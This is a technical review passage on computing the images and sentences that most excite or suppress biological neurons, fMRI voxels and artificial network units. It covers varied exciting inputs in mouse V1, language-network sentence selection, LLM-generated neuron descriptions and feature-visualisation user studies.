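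Xiao and Kreiman suggest combining the two methods, for instance by starting a direct search from an image computed with a model. In their tests on artificial units, starting from the best of the 1.4 million photographs improved the final result slightly in deeper layers and not at all in an early one, so the gain from starting with a model's image might also be modest. Adding evolved images to the training data could also improve the model, because it would then learn from some of the strong responses it had underestimated.

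## What can be learned beyond a single best image?

A search for the most exciting input (MEI) returns one image, but the unit may respond just as strongly to many others. Take the energy model of a complex cell, which squares and adds the outputs of two striped filters, and suppose that the filters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, are orthogonal and have length 1. Among images of length 1, every mix of the form

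$$x = \cos\theta\; w_1 + \sin\theta\; w_2$$

gives the maximum response of 1, because $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$. Changing $\theta$ slides the stripes across the receptive field.

Each gradient step strengthens the two filters in the image in proportion to how much of each it already contains, and everything else fades because the contrast is fixed. The search therefore ends at the optimal image nearest to its start. If it starts from noise containing 0.03 of $w_1$ and 0.04 of $w_2$, it ends at 0.6 and 0.8. If it starts from 0.04 and −0.03, it ends at 0.8 and −0.6. These two optimal images have zero correlation.

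Restarting the search many times would reveal this family, but only because all its members produce exactly the same response. If the second filter's squared output is weighted by 0.9 instead of 1, almost every search ends at $w_1$ or its negative, even though $w_2$ still produces 90% of the maximum response. Walker and colleagues' searches reached much the same image from different noise images. This makes it unlikely that they stopped at a lower local maximum, but it does not show that the neuron has only one effective image.

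### Searching for a varied set

To find such families, an optimiser can work on a whole set of images and reward it for being both exciting and varied. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* calls the results *varied exciting inputs* (VEIs). For each neuron, the group started with 20 copies of its MEI, added different noise to each, and changed them together to minimise

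$$L = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \max\!\left(0.85 - \frac{\hat r_i}{\hat r_{\text{MEI}}},\; 0\right) \;-\; \lambda \min_{i \ne j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

The first term penalises an image only if its predicted response falls below 85% of the MEI's. The second rewards the distance $d$ between the two most similar images in the set, measured pixel by pixel inside the neuron's MEI mask. The group tried many values of $\lambda$ and kept the largest that left all 20 images above 85%.

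Rewarding the average distance between images would have been a mistake, because it can favour duplicates. Suppose that four images can vary only along a line from 0 to 1. Placing two at each end gives an average distance of 0.67, while spacing them evenly gives only 0.56, so the optimiser would produce two pairs of duplicates. Rewarding the smallest distance favours even spacing, because the smallest distance is 0 for the duplicates and 0.33 for the evenly spaced images.

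The method gave the expected results on simulated cells. The 20 images for a simple cell were nearly identical, while those for a complex cell had stripes in different positions. The group used these cases to define a *diversity index*, which is 0 for an ideal simple cell and 1 for an ideal complex cell. Across 10,228 neurons in 14 mice, the index varied continuously between these values.

The group then showed the images to the mice. In 500 neurons from eight animals, the varied images evoked 75% of the MEI's response on average, below the predicted 85%. In a more detailed test on 149 neurons, 274 of 1,490 images fell significantly short of 85%. Some of the remaining images may also have fallen short, because 20 presentations of each were too few to reliably detect a moderate shortfall. From a power analysis, the group estimated that typical responses were 64% to 73% of the MEI's.

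The VEIs still evoked a strong response. As controls, the group used images that were closer to the MEI, pixel by pixel, than any of the VEIs. Random alterations of the MEI evoked 55% of the VEIs' response, and similar-looking patches of photographs evoked 63%. The neurons therefore tolerate particular changes to their preferred image, but not small changes in general. The differences between VEIs were also large enough for a mouse to see, since a decoder using the activity of the surrounding V1 population could distinguish two of a neuron's VEIs with a median accuracy of 80%.

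Photographs alone would have been a poor way to find these families. The group ran 41 million photograph patches through the model, and 0.006% had predicted responses at least 85% as strong as the MEI's. Only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such patches.

### Half fixed, half variable

Many of the neurons fitted neither textbook type. In one part of the receptive field, their VEIs all contained the same pattern. In the other part, the images looked like different cut-outs from a single sheet of texture. The group called this *bipartite invariance* and described it with a simple formula:

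$$x = m_V\, T + m_F\, x_{\text{MEI}}$$

Here $m_F$ is a mask for the fixed part, which comes from the matching part of the MEI, and $m_V$ is a mask for the variable part, which is a random crop from a texture $T$. To find $m_V$, the group located the pixels that varied most across a neuron's 20 VEIs. They tried masks of increasing size, optimised a texture for each, and chose the mask that best combined strong predicted responses with variety.

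If this is right, new cut-outs from the texture should work as well as the VEIs did. In the living mice, they evoked 86% of the VEIs' response. Images that treated the whole receptive field as variable evoked only 31%, so these neurons are not just complex cells that prefer textures. Both the fixed and variable parts contribute to the response, which fell to 74% when the group blanked out the fixed part of the MEI and to 33% when they blanked out the variable part.

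A two-part receptive field could also be an artefact of the microscope merging the signals of two neighbouring cells. The group therefore used electrodes to record from other mice and found similar diversity, which did not depend on how badly other cells contaminated a recording. Most of the closed-loop tests used neurons chosen for high diversity, but a random sample of well-predicted neurons gave consistent results.

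The purpose of this arrangement is less certain, because the evidence comes only from the model. In about 77% of 1,200 neurons, the variable part preferred finer patterns than the fixed part. The group then used the model to screen over a million crops from bird photographs in which people had traced the bird's outline. In the crops with the highest predicted responses, the outline tended to follow the boundary between the two parts. Such neurons might help separate an object from its background, but nobody has yet recorded their responses to these photographs.

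The group also asked how neurons acquire this tolerance, using the digital twin of the MICrONS mouse, whose wiring is partly known. They had first checked in three living mice that VEIs computed through the same kind of twin evoke about 80% of the MEI's response. In the MICrONS data, the receiving neuron in a connected pair had a diversity index 0.16 higher than the sending neuron on average. For pairs that ran close together without forming a synapse, the difference was 0.14, so most of the increase is unrelated to the synapse itself. The comparison also depends on only 19 sending neurons. The result agrees with Hubel and Wiesel's idea that tolerant cells combine the outputs of more selective ones, but is weak evidence for it.

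### Context around the receptive field

A stimulus outside the receptive field produces no response alone, but it can strengthen or weaken the response to a stimulus inside it. An MEI will mostly miss this effect. Let $a$ be the strength of the preferred pattern in the centre and $b$ the strength of a helpful pattern in the surround, and suppose that

$$f = a\,(1 + 0.2\,b)$$

If total contrast is fixed at $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, the best image has $b \approx 0.19$ and a response of 1.02. The search puts nearly all the contrast in the centre, so the surround looks unimportant. But if the experimenter keeps the centre at $a = 1$ and varies the surround $b$ from −1 to 1, the response ranges from 0.8 to 1.2. To study context, an experimenter should therefore keep the MEI in place and optimise only the area around it, once to raise the response and once to lower it.

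Earlier experiments by Fu and colleagues, summarised in *Functional bipartite invariance*, fit this reasoning. They found that a mouse neuron's MEI matches its conventionally mapped receptive field, while the surround's influence extends far beyond it. The fixed and variable parts of the bipartite neurons do not correspond to centre and surround, since neither part had a consistent position relative to the conventionally mapped field.

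Context may also partly explain why models of later areas are less accurate. In macaque cortex, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* found that models of 98% of V1 neurons passed an accuracy threshold, but models of only 52% of V4 neurons did. It suggests that V4 neurons have more complex preferences, and that the models lacked information about the image's surroundings and the images shown just before.

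### Preferences that shift with the animal's state

In Walker and colleagues' model, running speed and pupil size only scale a neuron's predicted response. Scaling doesn't change which image produces the highest response, so a neuron in this model has the same MEI whether the mouse is resting or running. In *State-dependent pupil dilation rapidly shifts visual feature selectivity*, Franke, Willeke and colleagues (2022) instead fed the behavioural measurements into the network together with the image, so the model could learn different preferences for different states.

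The group showed mice photographs in green and ultraviolet, the two bands mouse cones are sensitive to. For each neuron, they computed one MEI with the model's behavioural inputs set to a still mouse with a small pupil, and another with the inputs set to a running mouse with a large pupil. The shapes in the two images were largely the same, but in the active state the best colour shifted towards ultraviolet. The shift appeared in all six mice and took only seconds.

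A closed-loop test of 150 neurons showed that the computed images worked in general, with more than 65% of the neurons responding more strongly to their own MEI than to any other neuron's. To test the colour shift itself, Franke and colleagues used flickering random spots instead of computed images and sorted the recordings by pupil size. The preferred colour again shifted towards ultraviolet when the pupil was large, although at the front of V1 the shift appeared only when they compared more extreme pupil sizes.

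The widening of the pupil caused this shift. Eye drops that widened the pupil produced the shift even in mice that were sitting still. When drops narrowed the pupil, running still strengthened the neurons' responses but no longer moved their preference towards ultraviolet. A wide pupil can let in up to ten times as much light, which is probably enough to switch vision from the green-sensitive rods to the cones. Dimming the screen while the pupil stayed wide moved the preferences back towards green, as this explanation predicts.

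An MEI describes a neuron under particular conditions, including screen brightness and pupil width. If an experimenter computes it using average behavioural values and then tests it on a more alert animal, the image may excite the neuron less than predicted even if the model is correct.

### Images that suppress a neuron

An optimiser can also search for the image with the lowest predicted response. The result is informative only if the neuron fires at a moderate rate when nothing is on the screen, because a silent neuron cannot fire any less. The contrast must also stay fixed, or the search could fade the image to grey.

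For a linear unit, the least exciting image is the photographic negative of the MEI, so it adds nothing new. For the complex cell in the energy model, any image orthogonal to both filters gives a response of zero, so the least exciting images need not have anything in common. By contrast, *Dual-feature selectivity* found that many neurons in macaque V1 and V4 with a raised baseline had a distinct set of suppressive images that resembled one another but were not negatives of the preferred ones. A V1 neuron might prefer stripes of one orientation and be suppressed by a texture with a different orientation and fineness.

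The group measured this resemblance with DreamSim, a network that other researchers had tuned to match human judgements of similarity. For 293 of the 315 V1 neurons with graded responses, the most activating photographs were significantly more alike than random ones. The same was true of the least activating photographs for 281 of the 315.

The evidence from living animals is more limited for suppressive images than for exciting ones. For each neuron, the group took the test photograph with the lowest predicted response, out of 75 in V1 and 150 in V4, and checked the recorded response. In neurons with graded responses, the recorded response was typically near the bottom of the range and below baseline. In neurons that respond to only a few images, the prediction was no better than chance. The group tested the computed suppressive images only on independently trained models, not on animals.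 The study does cite separate recordings from V4 electrode arrays that also showed preferred and "anti-preferred" stimuli.

Knowing a neuron's most and least activating images helps to predict how it responds to other images. The group scored 200,000 images by their similarity to these two extremes for V4 neurons. In neurons with graded responses, the two scores explained 23% of the variance in the model's predictions on average, compared with 4% when random images replaced the extremes. Both extremes contributed to the 23%. The remaining variance can't be due to measurement noise, because the model's predictions contain none.

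### Describing neurons in words

Even with a set of images, someone still has to decide what they have in common. *Letting the neural code speak* uses a language model for this, in much the same way that researchers label artificial neurons. It covers the 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose responses the digital twins predicted fairly well.

The procedure begins with the 15 photographs that the twin predicts will excite the neuron most. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that handles both images and text, has already written a detailed caption for each one. It then reads the 15 captions and proposes what the neuron responds to. Its instructions are to use concrete visual terms, such as a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight instead of an eye, and to state which properties can vary without affecting the response. For neurons with a raised baseline, the model writes a separate description of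 the 15 least activating photographs.

To test a description, the language model turns it into several prompts, and an image generator, Imagen 4.0, draws a picture from each. Words don't specify exact position, size and angle well, so the computer shifts, scales and rotates each picture to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. The score depends on where that response falls among the twin's predictions for 1.2 million photographs. As a baseline, the group applied the same adjustments to random photographs.

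| Area and description | Threshold | Neurons reaching it with described images | With random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, exciting | Top 1% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V1, exciting | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, exciting | Top 1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V4, suppressive | Bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, suppressive | Bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions clearly contain information about what the twin's neurons respond to. For V1, they mention oriented edges and fineness of pattern. Researchers already knew about these features, but the procedure arrived at them without any instruction about visual neuroscience. The result for suppressive images in V1 may be weak because an exact orientation or stripe width is hard to specify in words, or hard to get an image generator to draw.

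Reaching the top 1% is less demanding than it sounds, because 12,000 of the 1.2 million photographs are in it, while the description summarises only the best 15. A description could miss much of what makes those 15 special and still pass. Random photographs are also a lenient control. *Dual-feature selectivity* found that images chosen to excite one neuron often strongly excite others in the same area, so some of the success may come from features that many neurons share. Using pictures made from another neuron's description as the control would show how specific the descriptions are.

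All these scores come from the digital twins. The same twin chose the photographs and scored the new pictures, so if it overestimates a neuron's response to some feature, the description will include that feature and the twin will score the resulting pictures too highly. The language model, the image generator and the twins' networks also probably learned from similar photographs, which the group acknowledges could inflate the agreement between them. The next step would be to show the pictures to the monkeys.

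### Does a preferred stimulus matter to the population code?

Some neuroscientists object that these methods reveal little about what a neuron contributes to vision, because the brain reads the activity of many neurons together. Suppose neuron A responds to the sum of two features, $u + v$, and neuron B to their difference, $u - v$. Another brain area can recover $u$ exactly by adding half of A's response to half of B's. A's preferred stimulus, however, is an equal mixture of both features, which does not show that A helps to signal $u$ alone.

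A neuron may even be least useful near its preferred stimulus. Take a neuron whose firing rate depends on the angle $\theta$ between the stimulus and its favourite:

$$r = 10 + 10\cos\theta$$

Turning the stimulus by 10 degrees lowers the rate by only 0.15 at the peak, but changes it by 1.7 at 90 degrees from the peak. Neurons that are responding moderately therefore supply most of the information the brain needs to detect small changes in the stimulus. The decoding result for VEIs is related, since the population can distinguish images that evoke nearly the same response in one of its neurons.

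*Letting the neural code speak* argues that single neurons have seemed hard to interpret partly because experimenters tested them on too few images. For most of the V1 and V4 neurons, a search through over a million photographs found extremes that a short description can capture. This counters the claim that such neurons have no describable preference, but not the claim that the preference matters little, and the paper says its results don't settle the debate.

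A better reply is to show that preferences predict something about the population. The same paper tested whether pairs of neurons whose preferred photographs evoke similar population activity also have similar descriptions. The two similarities correlated at 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1. The relationship is real but weak, and it again concerns only the images that excite each neuron most.

Franke and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they used the shift in single neurons' preferences to predict how well a decoder would work on the whole population. If neurons become more sensitive to ultraviolet when the mouse is active, their joint activity should carry more information about ultraviolet objects. They recorded from about 800 to 1,100 neurons at a time and trained a decoder to tell two objects apart. The decoder did better in the active state, and in all four mice the improvement was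 larger for ultraviolet objects than for green ones. No one has tested whether the mouse itself sees ultraviolet objects better when its pupils widen.

The objection also applies less to the fitted model than to the MEI. A model of hundreds of neurons predicts all their responses to any image, including moderate responses, so researchers can use it to study the population directly. Franke and colleagues also did this by searching for images that would reproduce the model's whole pattern of activity instead of maximising one neuron's response. Most of these reconstructions had more contrast in green for a resting mouse, and the contrast shifted towards ultraviolet for an active one.

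## Does the method work on human brain responses, and with sentences?

Researchers can rarely place electrodes in a healthy person's brain, so most experiments on people use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, and records one value every second or two for each *voxel*, a small cube of brain tissue. The experimenter tries to drive a single voxel or the average response of all voxels in a region.

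A voxel 2.6 millimetres across probably holds several hundred thousand neurons, and they may not all prefer the same thing. If half of them responded to food and half to places, a search for the strongest stimulus would find something that combines the two, such as directions to a restaurant, even though no neuron prefers restaurants.

The signal is also slow. It peaks about six seconds after the event that caused it, and by then a reader has moved on by a dozen words or more. Encoding models for continuous speech or text therefore add up the effects of several earlier moments:

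$$\hat r(t) = \sum_{d \in \{2,4,6,8\}} w_d \cdot a(t-d)$$

Here $a(t-d)$ contains the features of the words from $d$ seconds earlier, and $w_d$ contains their weights. Experimenters usually test whole sentences or paragraphs because the responses to neighbouring words overlap.

Brain responses measured by scanning are slow, which limits the number of trials. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues showed each sentence for two seconds, followed by a four-second pause. Showing 1,000 sentences took almost two hours of scanning, while Walker and colleagues' mice saw 6,000 images in about an hour and a half. Each person read each sentence only once, because people lose interest in repeated sentences. The group therefore estimated the noise ceiling by comparing different people's responses to the same sentence.

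### Images for human brain areas

Nobody has yet shown people the images computed for the amygdala. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* reports fitting encoding models to recordings from 20 people who watched the film *500 Days of Summer*, then evolving images for the whole amygdala and for four of its subregions. For three of the four subregions, the models predicted a higher response to images made for that subregion than to images made for other targets.

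Those models were also weak. In the amygdala, predicted and recorded activity correlated at 0.046 on average, which corresponds to about 0.2% of the variance in the signal. The average correlation in early visual cortex was 0.217. Much of the remaining variance in the amygdala is presumably noise, or a response to things that a model of single film frames cannot represent, such as the dialogue. Still, a model this weak has many errors that an optimiser could exploit.

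One control suggests that the models learned real differences between the amygdala's four subregions. A classifier could tell which subregion an image targeted 70% of the time, even for people whose data it had not been trained on. When the researchers instead made images for four random groups of amygdala voxels, the classifier was right 27% of the time, little better than guessing. The differences in the recordings therefore hold across people, but it remains unknown whether the images would engage those subregions in a living brain.

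*Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* describes the NeuroGen experiments, in which people viewed optimised images and their brain responses changed.

Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2025), in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*, also tested their images on people. They looked for images that make two visual areas respond alike, or that raise one area's response while lowering the other's. They built their encoding models from the brain responses of eight people, who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs in a powerful scanner. The models captured 78% of the explainable variance in V1 and 53% in V4 on new photographs, but only 61% and 39% on artificial images.

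The group used the models to predict each person's response to 73,000 photographs and picked out those with extreme predictions, which required no gradient. The photographs with a high predicted response in V1 and a low one in V4 had fine detail all over, such as dense green vegetation. Those with the opposite pattern showed objects on a plain background, such as a plane in the sky. Cluttered plates of food had high predicted responses in both areas, and empty skies had low ones.

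The selected photographs contain much that is irrelevant to the response. When Gifford and colleagues repeated the search in other photograph collections, they again found fine detail and objects, but not always vegetation or planes. They also evolved new images with a generator. Once an image reached the desired predicted responses, the algorithm began to favour images that compress to a smaller file, which removed unnecessary content. This left a uniform fine pattern for V1, and a few small object-like shapes on a plain background for V4. The group reports only predicted responses to these generated images.

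Six new people then saw the photographs chosen for V1 and V4. Two areas and four combinations of high and low responses gave eight effects to check, and seven appeared. The exception was V4's response to the photographs meant to raise activity in V4 and lower it in V1. This may be because the V4 model was less accurate than the V1 model. It may also be that V4 receives most of its visual input through V1, so an image that produces little response in V1 may give V4 little to respond to.

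The group also controlled the pattern of activity across voxels. For a batch of images, they calculated how similar the patterns evoked by each pair of images were, separately in V1 and V4, and searched for batches on which the two areas agreed or disagreed. This worked in the new participants for both agreement and disagreement. Many of the photographs on which V1 and V4 agreed had sky in the upper half. In both areas, the voxels that cover the upper visual field respond weakly to a plain sky, which explains the agreement.

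### Sentences that raise or lower the response of the language network

Tuckute and colleagues applied the same idea to the *language network*, a set of frontal and temporal regions, mainly in the left hemisphere, that respond much more to language than to other input. They located the network in each participant with a separate task and averaged the responses of all its left-hemisphere voxels, treating them as a single unit.

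Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in the scanner. For each sentence $s$, the group took the internal activations of GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, at the last word. This gives a list $h(s)$ of 1,600 numbers, from which a linear map predicts the network's average response:

$$\hat r(s) = w \cdot h(s) + b$$

The group penalised large weights to avoid fitting noise, because there were more weights than sentences. On held-out sentences, the predictions correlated with the responses at 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56, so the model captured a little under half of the explainable variance. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* suggests that a bigger language model might do better.

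Finding the best sentence is harder than finding the best image because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. For their main test, Tuckute and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing from existing sentences. They ran about 1.8 million sentences from books, websites and other sources through the model, and kept the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. "Turin loves me not, nor will" was among the highest, and "We were sitting on the couch" was among the lowest.

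In a smaller experiment, the group did use the gradient, changing random sentences to raise or lower the predicted response. They then presented both sets of sentences to people whose data had not been used to build the model. The table compares responses to these sentences with responses to ordinary ones.

| Source of the sentences | Presentation | New readers | Sentences meant to drive | Sentences meant to suppress |
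|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from 1.8 million | Mixed with ordinary sentences | 3 | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
| Selected from 1.8 million | Blocks of five of the same kind | 4 | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |
| Random sentences changed with the gradient | Mixed with ordinary sentences | 2 | 57% higher | Not lowered |

The selected sentences increased or suppressed the network's response as intended, with both ways of presenting them. The percentage changes can be misleading because they are relative to the network's response to ordinary sentences in each experiment. When that response is small, a modest difference becomes a large percentage. In the mixed experiment, the response to driving sentences was 0.27 standard deviations above the response to ordinary ones, and the response to suppressing sentences was 0.29 below it.

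Testing the sentences on new people gives stronger evidence than testing them on the same brains used to fit the model, since the model must have captured preferences that readers share. However, the comparison sentences were ordinary, not strong controls like the best photographs in the single-neuron experiments. The results therefore show that the model can find sentences that produce responses well above average, but not how close those responses come to the strongest possible.

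The model predicted responses to individual sentences less well. Its predictions correlated with the three readers' average responses at 0.43 over all 1,500 sentences, but the 500 extreme sentences raised that figure. On the 1,000 ordinary sentences, the correlation was 0.30. The group puts this at 77% of the highest possible value, 0.39, which they estimated by adding simulated noise to the model's own predictions. That method assumes that true responses vary no more than the predictions do, so the ceiling may be too low. The ceiling of 0.56 for five readers would correspond to about 0.46 for three, and 0.30 is 65% of that.

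The group had thousands of people rate the sentences to find out what the effective ones had in common. The network responded more strongly to sentences that were surprising, hard to picture or uncommon. It responded most to sentences with middling ratings for grammar and plausibility, and only weakly to near-nonsense or sentences that were easy to understand. Many of the driving sentences were odd scraps of web text, so some of their effect probably comes from being hard to read. General mental effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same pattern did not appear throughout the brain. Surprise alone is not enough either, since models that used only a measure of surprise predicted the responses much less well than GPT2-XL's activations did.

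### Turning an encoding model into a description, and the description into text

Once effective sentences have been found, someone still has to work out what they have in common. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, automated this step and then tested the resulting explanations in the scanner. *Letting the neural code speak* similarly describes neurons in words, but scored its descriptions only on digital twins.

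Three people had listened to about 20 hours of stories, and the group fitted encoding models to each voxel using the activations of two language models, LLaMA and OPT. For each voxel, the LLaMA-based model predicts a response to every one-, two- and three-word phrase in the stories. GPT-4 reads a sample of 30 from the 50 phrases with the highest predicted responses and suggests five themes, such as "food preparation" or "measurements". It then writes new phrases on each theme, and the theme whose phrases get the highest predicted response becomes the voxel's explanation. Finally, GPT-4 writes a story in which each paragraph focuses on the explanation of a different voxel.

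The group chose 17 voxels per person. They started with those for which the LLaMA and OPT models agreed best about the phrases, and selected by hand a set with varied explanations. The same three people then read the stories in the scanner. The score for voxel $v$ is its average response to its own paragraph minus its average response to the other 16:

$$d_v = \bar r_v(v) - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j \ne v} \bar r_v(j)$$

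GPT-4 wrote all the paragraphs, so its general style cannot explain a positive score. Using other neurons' MEIs as controls has the same advantage.

Of the 51 voxels, 41 had positive scores, compared with about 26 expected by chance. The average score was 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect was significant in each person. Responses also peaked about six seconds after the key phrases appeared, as expected if the phrases caused them. Other voxels with the same explanation responded to the paragraphs too, though somewhat less strongly. The models were built from responses to spoken words and tested with written ones, so the preferences concern what the words mean rather than how they sound.

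The measured effect was much smaller than predicted. In the participant who read the most stories, the average score was 0.26, compared with a predicted 1.49. The text was so full of the chosen theme that the models had to extrapolate, and some of their predictions were more than ten standard deviations from the mean. After capping such predictions and allowing for noise, Antonello and colleagues estimated that scores between 0.53 and 0.83 were achievable, so the stories reached about a third to a half of the estimated achievable score. The models were better at predicting which voxels would score higher than others, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and measured scores.

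When a voxel failed to respond, the text was seldom the cause. The paragraphs matched their explanations and raised the encoding models' predictions, and how well a paragraph matched its explanation had almost no relation to whether the voxel responded. Agreement between the LLaMA and OPT models predicted the response much better. An experimenter can calculate this agreement before the scan, so it is useful for choosing which voxels to test.

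### What a short description leaves out

A short phrase describes only part of a voxel's response. Antonello and colleagues compared their full models with models based on the answer to one yes-or-no question about the text, such as whether it mentions food. The single-question models reached about half the correlation of the full ones. When the group tried to drive a voxel with two different explanations, usually only one worked. A phrase can also be too narrow. One voxel's explanation was "birthdays", but the group thinks the voxel more likely responds to social gatherings in general.

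The same procedure works on whole regions. In one participant, the group tested eight regions with known preferences, and all eight responded to the paragraphs written for them. The explanations mostly matched earlier research, such as body parts for a region that responds to pictures of bodies.

Three of the eight regions respond to places, and each of them also responded to the paragraphs written for the other two. Antonello and colleagues therefore looked for text that would raise one region's response and lower the others'. Text naming locations singled out the retrosplenial cortex, and text about unappetising foods singled out the parahippocampal place area. They failed to single out the third region, because text about spatial positions and directions drove all three. The food result shows that a description can separate regions without describing what any of them mainly responds to.

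The group also searched the prefrontal cortex for small regions that earlier studies might have missed. They defined hundreds of candidate patches in two people and kept those on which the LLaMA and OPT models agreed. In one person, 47 of 73 patches responded significantly to text on their theme, but in the other only 21 of 128 did. Clock times, measurements, dialogue and one person recognising another were among the themes that appeared in similar places in both people.

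In the language network, by contrast, the group found no text that would drive one of the five regions while suppressing the rest. This supports Tuckute and colleagues' decision to treat the network as one unit, but the search could also have failed because the encoding models miss a difference between the regions. The regions' responses across all the themes are more direct evidence. They were more alike than those of 94% of random pairs of similar-sized regions in one person, and 99% in the other.

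### Replacing the gradient

Selection and prompted writing both avoid the problem that words cannot change gradually. They also keep the text close to the language on which the encoding model was trained. Tuckute and colleagues found that many of their gradient-edited sentences had turned into something like lists of words, which the model had never seen during training, and they suspect that this is why those sentences failed to lower the response. Having human authors or a language model write the sentences constrains them in the same way that an image prior constrains generated pictures.

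Antonello and colleagues tried two more direct ways of producing text. In the first, while a language model was writing, they pushed its activations in the direction that increased the encoding model's predicted response. A weak push had little effect, and a strong one made the language model repeat the same word. The group judged this method by its predicted responses. For one participant, the resulting text raised the predictions of a separate encoding model, but less than the prompted stories did. For another, it did not raise them.

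In the second, they chose a checkerboard pattern of activity in the prefrontal cortex and used a decoding program, built to reconstruct text from brain recordings, to find text that might produce it. One participant read the text in the scanner, and the pattern did not appear reliably. The text was rambling and hard to follow, and the encoding model predicted responses to it much less accurately than responses to the prompted stories. The text may not be the only reason for the failure, because the brain may be unable to produce a checkerboard in that area.

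These comparisons show that an experimenter can drive human language areas without using gradients, but they don't show that gradients work poorly for text in general. The gradient-edited sentences did raise the language network's response, and only two people read them. No experiment has yet compared selection, prompted writing and gradient editing on the same voxels in the same readers.

Each substitute also has a limit. A prompted story can only express what fits into the explanation and a few key phrases. Selection can use everything the encoding model has learned, but it cannot find a sentence that nobody has written. If the best sentence improves as slowly with sample size as the best photograph did in Xiao and Kreiman's tests, searching 18 million sentences instead of 1.8 million would raise the best predicted response only a little, and sentences that would drive much stronger responses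 could remain undiscovered.

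## What changes when the chosen unit is in an artificial vision network?

With an artificial unit, researchers don't need to fit a model or limit the number of trials, and they can check whether a computed image drives the unit by running the network once. The table lists the main differences between artificial units and neurons.

| | Neuron in an animal | Unit in an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
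| Response to a repeated image | Varies | Identical |
| Source of the gradient | A fitted model | The network itself |
| Images a researcher can test | Thousands in a session | Millions |
| Other units a researcher can read | A small sample | All of them |
| Stability | Recording and preferences can drift | Fixed unless someone changes the weights |

The generated image usually drives the unit. Xiao and Kreiman's tests showed this even for images made without using the gradient. It is less certain that such an image shows what the unit does when the network processes ordinary photographs.

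Even when the gradient is exact, an optimised image can mislead people about how a unit responds to photographs. Take the formula $3x_1 - x_2$ again, which was a faulty model of a neuron that adds the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, and suppose that an artificial unit really does compute it. The optimiser's best image, with $x_1 \approx 1.34$ and $x_2 \approx -0.45$, now produces the calculated activation of 4.47. But if the two pixels are equally bright in every photograph, the unit's activation on photographs is always $2x_1$, so there it only measures brightness. Someone who saw the optimised image would conclude that the unit detects a bright pixel next to a dark one.

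### From dataset search to feature visualisation

Researchers can learn what a unit responds to by searching a dataset for the images that activate it most. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues considered it needlessly restrictive to use only existing images, and optimised the input instead. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), which restates their method, compares it to training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The method therefore works on any network whose gradient can be computed.

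The idea of looking for preferred inputs came from neuroscience, where experimenters had shown people many pictures and found neurons that fire in response to a particular person, such as Halle Berry. Doing the same with an artificial network requires pictures similar to its training data, and a researcher may not know what that data was. Images can be optimised instead, but without restrictions they tend to be full of noise, and much of the later work tried to prevent this. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) introduced a generator network as the image prior, three years before Ponce and colleagues published their searches in monkeys. A generator makes the images much easier to recognise, but Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, object that nobody can then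 tell which parts of an image come from the unit and which from the generator.

In their 2017 article *Feature Visualization*, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert popularised a method that needs no generator. They treated the image as a sum of wave patterns and gave the coarse waves more weight than the fine ones. They also shifted, rotated or otherwise slightly altered the image at every step, so that it had to keep activating the unit despite these changes. The method can produce a varied set of images for one unit.

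Supporters of the method argued that it isolates what causes a unit to respond. Photographs that activate a detector of dogs' eyes usually show the whole face, so they don't show whether the unit responds to the eye or the face. An optimised image need not include the face if the eye is enough to activate the unit. If supporters are right, people who see the optimised images should be better at predicting what the unit will do.

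### Do the images help people predict a unit's response?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet), an older image classifier, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each unit was one of the network's filters, with its activation averaged over all positions. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The 18 reference images came from Olah's method in some trials and were photographs in others.

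Ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, and they were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for synthetic images and 91% for photographs, and experts did no better than lay people. Participants still did better with photographs when they saw only one strongly activating image.

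People who interpret a network usually want to know how it handles natural images, so asking participants to judge photographs was the right test for that purpose, even if it gave photographs an unfair advantage. The test was also easy, because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range.

Testing the argument about causes requires a different experiment, because two unrelated photographs differ in many ways. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used two copies of one strongly activating photograph. In one copy, a plain square covered the place where it reduced the unit's activation most, and in the other it covered the place where it reduced the activation least. Participants picked the copy they thought still activated the unit more strongly. Someone who knows whether the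 unit responds to the eye or to the whole face should find this choice easier.

Fifty crowdworkers in each group were right 67% of the time with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with various kinds of natural or mixed images, and 60% with none. If people either know the answer or guess, 67% means they knew it in 34% of trials, and 60% means they knew it in 20%. So the images helped somewhat, but the synthetic ones had no detectable advantage over the other kinds. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored about 63%. The two lead researchers took the test too and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores. But covering a feature with a square of fixed size is a crude way to remove it, and a more precise alteration might have shown a difference.

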